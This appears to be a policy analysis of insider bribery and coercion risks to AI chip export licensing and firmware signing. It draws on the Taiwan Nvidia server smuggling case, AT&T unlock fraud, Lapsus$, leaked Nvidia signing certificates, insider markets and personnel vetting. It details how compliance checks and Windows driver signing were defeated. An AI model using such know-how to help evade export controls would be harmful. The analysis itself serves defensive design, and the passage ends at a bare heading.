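On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged a manager surnamed Chang at Nvidia's Taiwan office with helping to release 130 B300 servers to a false customer. Seventy-four of the servers reached China. No court has tested the charges, but if they are true, this is the closest known case to a corrupt approval of an operating license, because Chang's part was to confirm a customer check that the whole order depended on.

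The order had to pass several safeguards, according to the prosecutors' account in Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), from Taiwan's national news agency CNA. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist and document who would use the servers and for what, and both Nvidia and Supermicro verified the documents. Resale was forbidden. For large orders, staff from both companies also had to visit the site. CNA's Chinese report puts the threshold at eight servers.

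The alleged organizers, two men surnamed Chen, ran a Taiwanese company called Flying Tiger Technology. They got it onto the whitelist in early 2025 and found a buyer that summer. According to *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026), a Supermicro sales manager surnamed Lin put them in touch with Chang and told them how Supermicro reviewed orders so that they could prepare the right papers. The head of Albatron, a Supermicro distributor, arranged for his company to place the order and advance the money, which spared Flying Tiger a check on the source of its funds.

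Flying Tiger said it would install the servers in rented space at Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data center company. On September 10, 2025, Chang, Lin and several other defendants inspected the site, along with Nvidia and Supermicro employees who knew nothing of the scheme. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation as if it were a lease. Prosecutors say the space it had actually rented had far too little rack room, power and bandwidth for 130 servers. Chang nevertheless emailed senior people at Nvidia that the check was complete and asked them to approve the order, according to the Chinese-language CNA report *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026).

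A simple calculation from the original power estimate could have exposed the fraud. 三立新聞網's *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／真機房一招騙稽查 排線燈號會亮連專家也中招* reports that the original quotation estimated 100 kilowatts and that Lin changed this to 1.3 megawatts before passing it to Chang. Split across 130 servers, 100 kilowatts is less than 800 watts each, too little to run even one B300 chip at full power. The altered figure allows 10 kilowatts per server, which looks plausible on paper. The change could also help Chang's defense, since Lin would have had less reason to falsify the figure if Chang was in on the plan.

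Supermicro agreed to sell, and the servers left in three deliveries of 2, 64 and 64. According to prosecutors, 50 servers went to China through Indonesia, 16 went there directly, and 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officials noticed irregularities in the last delivery and stopped the remaining 56, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Customs officials caught those servers at the border, but the case began with a drug investigation, according to 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*. If so, luck played a large part, as it did in the discovery of Fina's certificates.

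### The charges and the replies

Eight people, including Chang and two Supermicro managers, face charges of breach of trust and forgery. Prosecutors charged a ninth man in a related case about money taken from Albatron. One of the two Chens is still at large. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that breaking American chip export rules is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, which explains the choice of charges. Prosecutors want the maximum of five years in prison for Chang and three others. They call Chang the "key figure" in the release of the servers and accuse him of hiding that Flying Tiger lacked funds and that the money came from Chinese companies.

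Nvidia first said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations, and has since defended Chang. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to the US House of Representatives on December 2 that he could not tell exactly why prosecutors had charged Chang and that an internal investigation had found no wrongdoing by him, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA法務長國會作證 稱不解台灣檢方為何起訴涉走私案員工* (2026). Supermicro, by contrast, told the Associated Press that the arrests of two of its former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. No verdict had been reported by early December.

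Neither CNA nor the Associated Press mentions any payment to Chang. Prosecutors do allege gains by others:

- The Chen who is at large received more than $21.2 million from the resale of the 74 servers.
- A second Supermicro manager, surnamed Wang, hinted to Lin that he knew the servers were going to China, and Lin agreed to give him a share.
- Lin, the head of Albatron and a friend of Lin's diverted about NT$39 million (roughly $1.2 million) from Albatron with the help of false invoices.

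The Taipei Exchange fined Albatron itself only NT$1 million, about $31,000, for serious failings in its controls on sales and purchasing, according to 三立新聞網's *違法轉運高階伺服器至中國！青雲高層遭聲押 櫃買祭百萬重罰*.

### From $21.2 million to a figure per chip

Prosecutors give the exact sum as $21,205,531, or about $286,600 for each of the 74 servers. Supermicro's standard B300 server holds eight chips, and the 10 kilowatts per server in the altered quotation fits a machine of that size. Nvidia also sells 72-chip racks, but these need well over ten times as much power. At eight chips per server, the sum comes to about $36,000 per chip.

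It is less clear whether this is profit or revenue. CNA's Chinese report calls it unlawful gain, which suggests profit, while the English version says "illicit proceeds", which could mean either. Mills values the 56 seized servers at over $15 million, or about $268,000 each. That is close to $286,600, so $286,600 could be the sale price. But then the smugglers would have sold B300 servers for much less than Chinese dealers had charged for the older B200 servers. If each server cost $268,000 and the smugglers made $286,600 on top, the buyers paid about $555,000, which is closer to the dealers' prices.

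The $36,000 therefore seems more likely to be profit than revenue, though the evidence is thin. If it was revenue and included a 50% markup, the gain was only about $12,000 per chip.

Operating licenses might not have prevented the fraud, because the same false approval would have entitled all 1,040 chips to licenses. But once investigators uncovered the fraud, the issuer could have cut off the 592 chips that reached China. Without such licenses, the buyers can keep using those chips.

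### The bribes that unlocked AT&T's phones

A better-documented case shows how little insiders may charge. The phone company AT&T sold phones at a discount or on installment plans, and locked them to its network so that customers could not take them to a competitor. Employees could unlock a phone by submitting its identity number. Muhammad Fahd bribed employees to unlock phones that did not qualify, and charged the phones' owners for the service.

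According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Fahd approached an AT&T employee through Facebook in 2012 under a false name, then had that person recruit others at a call center near Seattle. When AT&T introduced a new unlocking system in 2013 that made improper requests harder, he hired a programmer to write malicious software, which the employees installed on the company's computers. The software let him unlock phones remotely in large numbers, so the employees only had to keep his access working instead of entering each request.

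AT&T's investigators counted 1,900,033 phones and put the company's losses at about $201 million. Fahd paid more than $1 million in bribes, including $428,500 to one employee over five years. Per phone, AT&T lost about $106 and Fahd paid little more than 50 cents in bribes. Police in Hong Kong arrested Fahd in 2018. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and in 2021 a federal judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to pay about $200 million in restitution.

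Like a chip license, each AT&T unlock applied to a single device with its own identity number. The bribed staff still produced almost two million unlocks, because software can easily repeat a request. But an unlocked phone stayed unlocked, whereas an operating license expires. The gain per chip in the Taiwan case may have been more than 300 times AT&T's loss per phone, so a chip smuggler could afford to pay an insider far more.

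### A simple model of the bribe

Suppose a buyer holds *n* chips that will not run without licenses and gains *v* from each chip that a corrupt signature makes usable. The signature needs the help of *k* insiders. Each has a chance *p* of getting caught and would then lose *L*, counting wages, fines and years in prison as money. An insider who weighs this coolly will want at least *p* × *L*, so a deal is possible only if

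*n* × *v* > *k* × *p* × *L*.

The gain *v* depends on how long the chips keep running. If a working chip is worth $36,000 over three years, each day of use is worth about $33. If an insider makes a false entry in the customer record and the license server renews the licenses automatically, the chips run until someone finds the entry, and then until their current licenses expire, on average half a license's life later.

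For the insider's side, take a loss of $5 million and a 20% chance of getting caught, which gives a minimum bribe of $1 million. These two numbers are only for illustration. With licenses that last seven days, unless the table gives another figure, the results are:

| Situation | Chips | Days of use | Buyer's gain | Minimum total bribe | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware image without the license check | 10,000 | 1,095 | $361 million | $1 million | Yes |
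| False entry, found after 180 days | 10,000 | 183.5 | $61 million | $1 million | Yes |
| False entry, found after 14 days | 10,000 | 17.5 | $5.8 million | $1 million | Yes |
| The same, with 90-day licenses | 10,000 | 59 | $19 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Found after 14 days, three insiders needed | 10,000 | 17.5 | $5.8 million | $3 million | Yes |
| The same, with a 40% chance of getting caught | 10,000 | 17.5 | $5.8 million | $6 million | No |
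| Found after 14 days, one insider, fewer chips | 1,000 | 17.5 | $0.6 million | $1 million | No |

Faster detection helps most in these examples. Finding the entry in two weeks rather than six months cuts the buyer's gain by about 90%. Short licenses make a large difference only when detection is fast. If the entry goes unnoticed for six months, replacing 90-day licenses with seven-day ones reduces the gain by less than a fifth.

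Limiting the number of chips per approval also works well, but the limit has to apply to everything one person approves in a given period. Otherwise the insider can make ten entries of 1,000 chips each.

Requiring three insiders rather than one only triples the price, which a large buyer can still afford. The greater benefit may be that each additional person could refuse and report the offer, which raises *p* for all of them. In the Taiwan case, however, Wang allegedly found out and asked for a share instead. Someone in that position can also charge more than the minimum, because he can threaten to expose the others.

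The model applies only if the insider cannot sign licenses in advance. In Petrie's 2024 design, licenses have no expiry date, so an insider could sign three years' worth for each chip in one night, and removing the false entry later would have no effect. The random numbers in the 2025 design prevent advance signing.

The formula also treats people as more calculating than they are. The AT&T employees took far less than $1 million each, perhaps because they didn't expect to get caught. A coerced employee may want no money. A government that wants the chips for military work might value them at several times the market price. If the lower figure of $12,000 per chip is right, though, all the buyer's gains in the table fall by two-thirds, and three insiders would be enough to make the two-week fraud unprofitable even at a 20% chance of getting caught.

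### Would forged paperwork be cheaper?

A buyer will not bribe a signer if there is a cheaper way to get working chips. In *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, Stan (2026) notes that prosecutors describe a scheme that used false documents and no technical breach. Under a licensing system, a buyer with convincing papers could still deceive an honest licensing officer, whose signature would then serve the buyer as well as a corrupt one. Buyers may also be able to rent chips in other countries. 何 reports that Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of access.

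The objection is strong for operating licenses, at least while customer checks remain weak. The price of forged papers limits the bribe, so if they cost $500,000, a signer who wants $1 million will not find a buyer. Better checks would raise that limit, so a chipmaker that tightened them without protecting its signing system would make its signers more attractive targets.

But the Taiwan scheme, as prosecutors describe it, relied on more than forged documents. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* quotes a description of the companies' compliance system as "defeated from the inside". The forged papers would probably have failed if the people inspecting the data center had reported what they saw. Bribing a signer and forging papers are therefore less distinct than the objection suggests. The cheapest insider to bribe may be the sales manager who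 vouches for a customer.

The objection hardly applies to firmware. A lie about a customer would not persuade an honest release manager to sign an image without the license check, because the company does not intend to release such an image to anyone. A buyer who wants one has to corrupt or deceive the people who write, review or sign the code, or steal the key. As the table shows, such an image is also worth the most.

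## How do outsiders recruit or coerce employees?

A buyer who wants firmware without a restriction can work through an employee or pressure the chipmaker. The hacking group Lapsus$ tried to pressure Nvidia in February 2022, and the next month it advertised for insiders at other large companies.

### The demand that Nvidia lift its mining limit

Lapsus$ was a loose group with eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. It claimed to have stolen a terabyte of Nvidia's data and released about 150 gigabytes, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, did not name most victims, but the news reports it cites identify this one as Nvidia.

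Lapsus$ threatened to publish confidential Nvidia files unless the company issued an update that removed the cryptocurrency mining limit from its graphics cards. Nvidia did not comply. Lapsus$ then offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not establish whether anyone paid.

This is probably the closest public precedent for outsiders trying to force a chipmaker to lift a restriction. Nvidia could refuse because the worst it faced was a leak, and the restriction mattered mostly to miners. An AI chip smuggler would have more to gain. In the earlier example, firmware without a license check was worth $361 million to the owner of 10,000 chips.

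The leak also exposed data on about 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's stolen data is being used to disguise malware as GPU drivers*. Such data could help a recruiter choose whom to approach.

### Which keys leaked

The stolen files included two code-signing certificates that Nvidia's developers used for drivers and other programs, according to TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware*. Criminals then signed malware in Nvidia's name, so the matching private keys must have leaked too. Nvidia had evidently kept the keys where an intruder could copy them, which an HSM would normally prevent.

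Both Nvidia certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows normally requires a timestamp showing that a signature dates from before the certificate expired, but exempts certificates issued before July 29, 2015. A thief could therefore use the expired certificates to sign new malware in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that security researcher Bill Demirkapi drew attention to the certificates, and within hours another researcher, Florian Roth, had posted links to malware signed with them.

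Newer computers had some protection. If the Secure Boot setting was on, Windows 10 version 1607 and later required drivers to have a certificate with stricter identity checks, and Nvidia's two certificates were not of that type, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*.

Windows uses these certificates to verify software. Nvidia's chips use different keys to check their own firmware at boot, so nobody could use the certificates to make a chip accept altered firmware. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained a firmware key, though that does not rule it out. The group's demand suggests that it had none, because with such a key it could have signed unrestricted firmware itself.

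AI chips could have the same trouble with expired keys as Windows did, because a chip without a trustworthy clock can't check whether a key has expired.

### What Samsung lost

Days later Lapsus$ published about 190 gigabytes of data from Samsung, which makes both phones and chips. The group's list of the contents, quoted by Security Affairs, includes source code for biometric unlocking, for programs that run in a protected area of the processor, and for the bootloaders of all recent devices. A bootloader starts a device and typically checks the software it loads. The list also includes confidential code from the chip designer Qualcomm.

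Samsung confirmed only that the thieves had taken some source code for its Galaxy devices, and said they had taken no personal information about customers or employees, according to MSSP Alert. Neither Samsung's statement nor the group's list mentions signing keys. A thief can search bootloader code for mistakes that would let unsigned software run, but cannot use that code to sign software.

On March 10, 2022, after data stolen from Nvidia and Samsung had leaked, Lapsus$ advertised for employees who would sell remote access to their employers' networks. Its targets included Microsoft, Apple, IBM and several phone companies, according to Security Affairs. No public evidence shows that an insider helped with either theft, and the Board's descriptions of the thefts mention no insider.

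### Paying an employee to approve a login

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some of the groups it studied paid employees and contractors for help. Some of these insiders handed over their passwords, some approved login prompts (phone messages that ask an employee to confirm a login is genuine), and some used their own access to do what the attackers wanted.

Lapsus$ offered phone company employees up to $20,000 a week, a rate of about $1 million a year, to carry out SIM swaps. The offer doesn't show that anyone was paid that much. In a SIM swap, an employee moves a customer's number to a phone the attacker controls, so the attacker receives the login codes sent to that number.

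Attackers could also get a login approved without paying. They sent an employee repeated login prompts, sometimes late at night, until the employee gave in, or they posed as the help desk and asked for approval. The company's records would show the same approval whether the employee was bribed, worn down or deceived, so a bribed employee could claim to have tapped the wrong button.

Some companies responded by replacing these prompts with physical security keys. The keys make accidental approval much harder, but a bribed employee can still plug one in and log in for the attacker. Likewise, better login security does little to stop a dishonest licensing officer at a chipmaker.

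### Recruitment since 2025

In 2025 a new group, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, took up the method. It appears to combine members of Lapsus$ and two other gangs. On October 5 it advertised for insiders at call centers, phone companies, and gaming, hosting and online software companies in countries such as the United States, Britain and France, according to Unit 42 (2025), Palo Alto Networks' security research team. In November it offered insiders a share of any ransom their employer paid, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

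The group's rates for access were 25% for a computer connected to a company's central Windows directory and 10% for certain login and cloud accounts, according to CYFIRMA's *Resurgence of Scattered Lapsus$ hunters*. The group wanted access only to companies with revenue above $500 million, a threshold any large AI chipmaker would exceed.

The group found an insider at CrowdStrike, an American security company. On November 21 CrowdStrike confirmed that an employee had shared pictures of his screen. It told SecurityWeek that it had identified and dismissed him the month before, and denied that the hackers had compromised its systems. The hackers said they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the network, according to Unit 42 (2025). The same day, they posted a message to reassure other would-be insiders.

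CrowdStrike caught its insider far sooner than Avaya caught Brad Pearce, but detecting intruders is CrowdStrike's business. Catching an insider quickly would also help a chipmaker less if the insider had already got a firmware image signed.

### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

Criminals also bribed overseas customer support agents at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. The agents copied customers' addresses, phone numbers, government IDs and partial bank details, according to Fortune (2025). The criminals used this information to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused and offered the same sum for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Coinbase estimated that the breach would cost it between $180 million and $400 million, according to Fortune.

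The support agents had no access to the private keys that control customers' money, and Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) states that the thieves obtained no passwords, keys or funds directly. Separating support work from the keys therefore limited the theft, but the customer records were enough to do great harm.

A chipmaker's support records would be similarly useful to a smuggler, who could use an honest customer's chip identities and contact details to pose as that customer and request a replacement license for a chip that had supposedly failed. The risk extends to contractors. Coinbase customers sued TaskUs, an outsourcing company, for negligence, which TaskUs denied. A person familiar with the incident told Fortune that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully.

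### The market for insiders

TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders* summarizes a two-year study of forums and messaging channels, published in 2026. It describes a market with brokers, referral bonuses and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the insider delivers. The most valuable insiders could approve something, such as a payment or an account recovery. This fits the AT&T and Taiwan cases, and a licensing officer would have the same kind of authority. TrendAI, which sells security products, expects demand for insiders at AI companies to rise, mainly because of their models and data. Its summary does not mention chip licenses.

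Insiders also look for buyers. Flashpoint, another security company, found about 34 posts a day in the year to July 2026, and insiders offering their own access wrote 75% of those it counted, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* (2026). (The article gives 12,653 posts for July 2026 alone, but 34 posts a day would take a year to reach that total.) Most of the posts were probably minor, since Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* lists only 15 notable ones for October 2026, eight of them from people selling insider services.

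The known prices are mostly low. The table adds figures from ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* (2026), which reports on TrendAI's study, and from eSecurity Planet's *Insiders Become Prime Targets for Cybercriminals*.

| Help wanted | Price | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a ban on a social media account | $1,000 to $7,000 | Market prices reported by ITPro |
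| Entering false tracking data at FedEx | $1,000 a day | One buyer's offer, also from ITPro |
| SIM swaps at American phone companies | $10,000 to $15,000 | Payments reported by eSecurity Planet |
| SIM swaps for Lapsus$ | Up to $20,000 a week | Advertisement |
| Access to CrowdStrike's network | $25,000 | The hackers' own statement |
| Unlocking AT&T phones | $428,500 over five years | Court case; the most that one employee received |

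All of these prices are below the $1 million minimum bribe in the earlier model, perhaps because many insiders expect to get away with it or have less to lose than the model assumes. The prices also reflect what the help is worth to the buyer. Nobody would pay $1 million to restore a social media account, but a smuggler with 10,000 idle chips might pay that much for a signature.

Public advertisements work best when thousands of employees have the access a criminal wants, as at a phone company. Only a few people at a chipmaker could approve a firmware release, so a recruiter would more likely contact them privately, as Muhammad Fahd did on Facebook with the first AT&T employee he recruited. A chipmaker watching criminal forums would probably miss such contact.

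### Threats against employees and their families

There is less public evidence of coercion than of bribery. According to Rapid7's *Insider-Assisted Attacks Prove Costly for Telecoms* (2021), criminals blackmail some insiders into helping them. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes one way to obtain blackmail material. American law lets online services give customer data to the authorities quickly in a life-threatening emergency, so attackers posed as police officers and sent false emergency requests. They could then use the data to take over the victim's accounts and look for private photographs.

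Some criminals have threatened violence. The Board heard of attackers "swatting" security professionals and their families by reporting false emergencies to send armed police to their homes. In 2026, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters swatted executives of companies it was extorting and harassed their children, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The site also reports that the remaining members of ShinyHunters, one of the gangs behind the group, escalated their attacks after Dutch police arrested a suspect in September 2026.

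The attackers in these cases wanted a ransom or an end to an investigation and did not try to make anyone sign anything, but the same threats could work on a release manager. The bribery model does not apply to someone who fears for a child, so higher pay or harsher penalties would hardly help.

Coercion is more dangerous for firmware than for licenses. An employee who makes a false customer entry because their family is threatened can report it once the family is safe, in time to stop further license renewals, but a report made after a firmware image is signed would come too late. A chipmaker could require a delay of several days between approving an image and signing it, which no single employee could waive. The attacker would then have to keep up the threat for days, and the employee would have more chances to report it.

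### The Tesla employee who reported a $1 million offer

In the summer of 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, contacted a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada. He then traveled there and socialized with the employee for several days before offering money for help installing malware that would steal Tesla's data. His associates planned to threaten to publish the data unless the company paid. The offer rose from $500,000 to $1 million, 40 times what the hackers said they would pay the CrowdStrike insider.

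The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. The employee kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents listened, and the FBI arrested Kriuchkov in August before anyone installed the malware. He pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiring to damage a protected computer, and the court sentenced him to the roughly ten months he had already spent in custody.

Three circumstances probably made it easier for the employee to report the offer. The employee had not yet done anything wrong, so reporting it did not mean confessing to a crime. The plan needed several meetings, which left the employee time to go to the company. Tesla took the report seriously and brought in the FBI, so the employee did not have to deal with the criminals alone.

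A recruiter can pay an employee for a small favor and later threaten to reveal it. A chipmaker could counter this by promising leniency to employees who come forward early, even if they have already taken money. Staff should also be able to report to someone outside their own department, since their manager may be part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege happened in Taiwan.

Paying employees a reward *R* for reporting an offer would also raise the minimum bribe in the earlier model from *p* × *L* to *p* × *L* + *R*, because an employee who accepts the bribe gives up the reward. With the same illustrative numbers, a $1 million reward would double the minimum bribe to $2 million. The company would have to limit rewards to offers that investigators could confirm, because employees might otherwise invent them.

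## What can personnel vetting catch, and what may a private employer do?

Tesla was lucky that the employee Kriuchkov approached refused $1 million. Vetting is an attempt to identify beforehand which employees would refuse such a bribe. The United States vets people who work with nuclear weapons more strictly than almost anyone else, checking their health, finances and conduct for as long as they hold the job. A private chipmaker could legally copy only some of these checks, and those would probably miss many people who might take a bribe.

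### Vetting for nuclear weapons work

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers military, civilian and contractor staff who work with American nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out the rules. A certifying official, normally the person's commander, reviews a background investigation, personnel records and a medical screening, then interviews the candidate. Members take drug tests, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Some members with command-and-control duties also face random polygraph (lie detector) tests. All members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and the standards also apply off duty, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014).

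The certifying official can suspend a member for up to three months at a time and a year in total. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) gives the example of someone who seems suicidal and is waiting for a mental health assessment. A second official must approve permanent removal.

The Energy Department, which builds the weapons, has its own Human Reliability Program (HRP). It also covers employees of the department's private contractors, so it is a closer model for a chipmaker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), as it stood in July 2026, a supervisor, medical staff, management and a security specialist each review every member once a year. The medical review includes an interview with a psychologist. Members take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and have two hours to appear for them. Anyone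 who has been off sick for five days in a row must see the program's medical staff before returning to normal duties.

An HRP supervisor who reasonably believes someone is unreliable must take them off sensitive work immediately and tell management within 24 hours. The warning signs include deceit, recurring money trouble and unusual stress. Any doubt about eligibility counts against the employee, but temporary removal alone is not a reason to stop their pay.

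### How many people lose their posts

In 1990 the PRP covered about 66,500 people. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a letter from Congress's audit agency, says the program had permanently removed less than 4% of its members a year for the past several years, which would be fewer than 2,700 people in 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) put removals at about 5,000 a year, citing a scientist who had seen Defense Department records. By the end of 2016 the program had shrunk to 10,603 members, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), although the Air Force certified another 36,464 guards under separate rules.

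Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) studied removals between 1992 and 2000 from an Energy Department program that the department later merged into the HRP. Doubts about a person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally caused less than 5% of the removals each year. Most of the others were due to retirements, paperwork delays or changes to the job. This figure is a share of removals, not of staff, so it cannot be compared with the PRP's 4%.

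Neither figure measures how many saboteurs or thieves the programs stopped. The reasons GAO lists for permanent removal from the PRP include substance abuse, negligence, serious convictions and poor health. These could make someone dangerous around a warhead, but few would identify a healthy, sober licensing officer who had agreed to take a bribe from a smuggler.

The programs also depend on colleagues to report problems. A Defense Department official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of a problem from colleagues. In one Navy case, colleagues knew that a man in the program carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and said he had no problem with killing. Nobody told his PRP supervisors, and he killed three people and then himself.

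### Rules for power companies and British contractors

Most private employers with sensitive systems work under lighter rules. The North American electric-grid standard CIP-004, for example, covers staff and contractors with access to the more important control systems. The power company must confirm each person's identity, check seven years of criminal history, and repeat the check at least every seven years. The company decides which convictions matter. The standard doesn't require a psychological interview, drug test or review of finances.

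CIP-004 is stricter about access. When someone leaves, the company has 24 hours to end their remote access and their right to enter unescorted. Every quarter it must confirm that everyone with access still has authorization. At Avaya, Brad Pearce generated licenses through former colleagues' accounts. Rules like these might have done more to stop him than another background check.

Britain extends government vetting to contractors whose work requires it. Security Check, the usual level for access to secret material, covers criminal records, credit history and the files of the security service MI5. Developed Vetting, the higher level, adds a long interview and a detailed look at the person's finances. A company cannot order either check for its own commercial reasons, because a government body has to sponsor the request. A British chip designer could use this system for staff who work with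 its signing keys only if the government decided that their work affected national security.

| Regime | Main checks | How often | Who can remove someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRP | Background, health, personnel file, interview, drug tests | Background every 5 years; observation all the time | Certifying official suspends; a second official approves permanent removal |
| HRP | The same, plus alcohol tests and a psychologist's interview | Every year | Supervisor, immediately; a senior manager revokes certification |
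| CIP-004 | Identity and criminal history | At least every 7 years | The power company |
| British Developed Vetting | Criminal, credit and MI5 records, finances, interview | Periodic reviews; staff report changes in between | The government withdraws the clearance |

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when very few people are guilty. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumes a polygraph with an "accuracy index" of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The Council considered this level of accuracy better than anyone should expect from a real polygraph.

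The examiner can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The first two rows below are the Council's figures, and the last two follow from them.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

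The strict setting classifies 99.5% of people correctly, but an employer who skipped the test and assumed everyone was loyal would be right about 99.9% of them. An employer also learns little about a person who passes at the strict setting, because the risk was only 1 in 1,000 before the test.

Suppose a chipmaker has 50 people with signing authority and the same 1-in-1,000 rate of corruption. There is a 95% chance that all 50 are honest, but the test's sensitive setting would still fail about eight of them. The rate could be much higher than 1 in 1,000, because a smuggler would seek out people who can sign. If a smuggler had already bribed one of the 50, the test would have an 80% chance of catching that person, but would also fail about eight honest colleagues. It could not detect someone who took a first bribe the following month.

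The arithmetic applies to any screening method, including psychological questionnaires and software that scores employees for risk. A second check can help if it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the first. Doctors often follow a screening test with such a check, but the National Research Council found none for the polygraph. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, though fear of the test might deter some wrongdoing and prompt confessions. The Energy Department later reduced the number of employees covered by its polygraph program from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

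### The executive who oversaw the search for himself

Peter Williams had a background that reassures employers. He worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). He then joined a company that became part of Trenchant, an American defense contractor that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. He must have passed government vetting at some point, although the agency would not tell The Nightly whether he still held a security clearance (*Peter Williams*).

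In April 2022, about six years after joining, Williams used a false name to contact Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells hacking tools. Over the next three years he stole eight components from Trenchant and sold them. His contracts were worth more than $4 million, but he received about $1.3 million. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

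Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied it to a portable hard drive, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. His "super user" access let him see all activity and logs on the network.

The company learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools. It opened an inquiry and had Williams, its newly promoted general manager, supervise the person running it. The company dismissed one of his subordinates, who denied stealing anything. Williams signed another sale in June 2025, knowing that the FBI was investigating, and sent the code days before he met FBI agents.

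No check before hiring could have found the Trenchant executive's crimes, which began six years later, and regular checks on his finances might not have helped much. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he earned more than $775,000 in 2024, so a $300,000 down payment on a house would not have looked strange. Bribe money would be much easier to notice in the accounts of a call-center worker, such as the AT&T employee who received $428,500.

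Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since 2020, and his wife wrote that she had urged him to step back from his responsibilities. An HRP-style interview might have picked this up. But both letters were written to seek a lighter sentence, and prosecutors blamed his taste for luxury. Many people with depression and a stressful job never steal anything, so an employer who treated those signs as evidence of disloyalty would, like the polygraph examiner, get many false alarms.

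Williams stole files. A corrupt executive at a chipmaker would instead want a signature, and could press a subordinate to approve a firmware release. The executive could also end up supervising the inquiry. A chipmaker can prevent that conflict of interest by having anyone who investigates a signing incident report to the board or an outside body, whatever the suspects' rank.

### Workers hired under false identities

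A background check can't screen an applicant who is using someone else's identity. North Korea has placed thousands of technology workers in remote jobs abroad under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the government. In 2024 the American security company KnowBe4 hired one as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because he was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4 noticed only when the laptop it had sent him began loading malware.

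The workers often need helpers in the United States to receive their company laptops and keep them online, so that the employee appears to be in the country. Christina Chapman, who ran such a "laptop farm" from her home in Arizona, was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and brought in about $17 million. In another case, prosecutors said that someone overseas used a company laptop to reach export-controlled files at a California defense contractor developing AI-powered equipment.

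There is no public evidence that such a worker has reached a chipmaker's signing system. The most exposed roles would probably be remote contract jobs in firmware development, customer support or database administration, which often involve little personal contact. False identities are easier to detect than future corruption. The employer can meet new staff in person, compare their faces with original documents, and hand over the laptop and security key at the same meeting. It could repeat the meeting before giving anyone signing authority.

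### What American law allows

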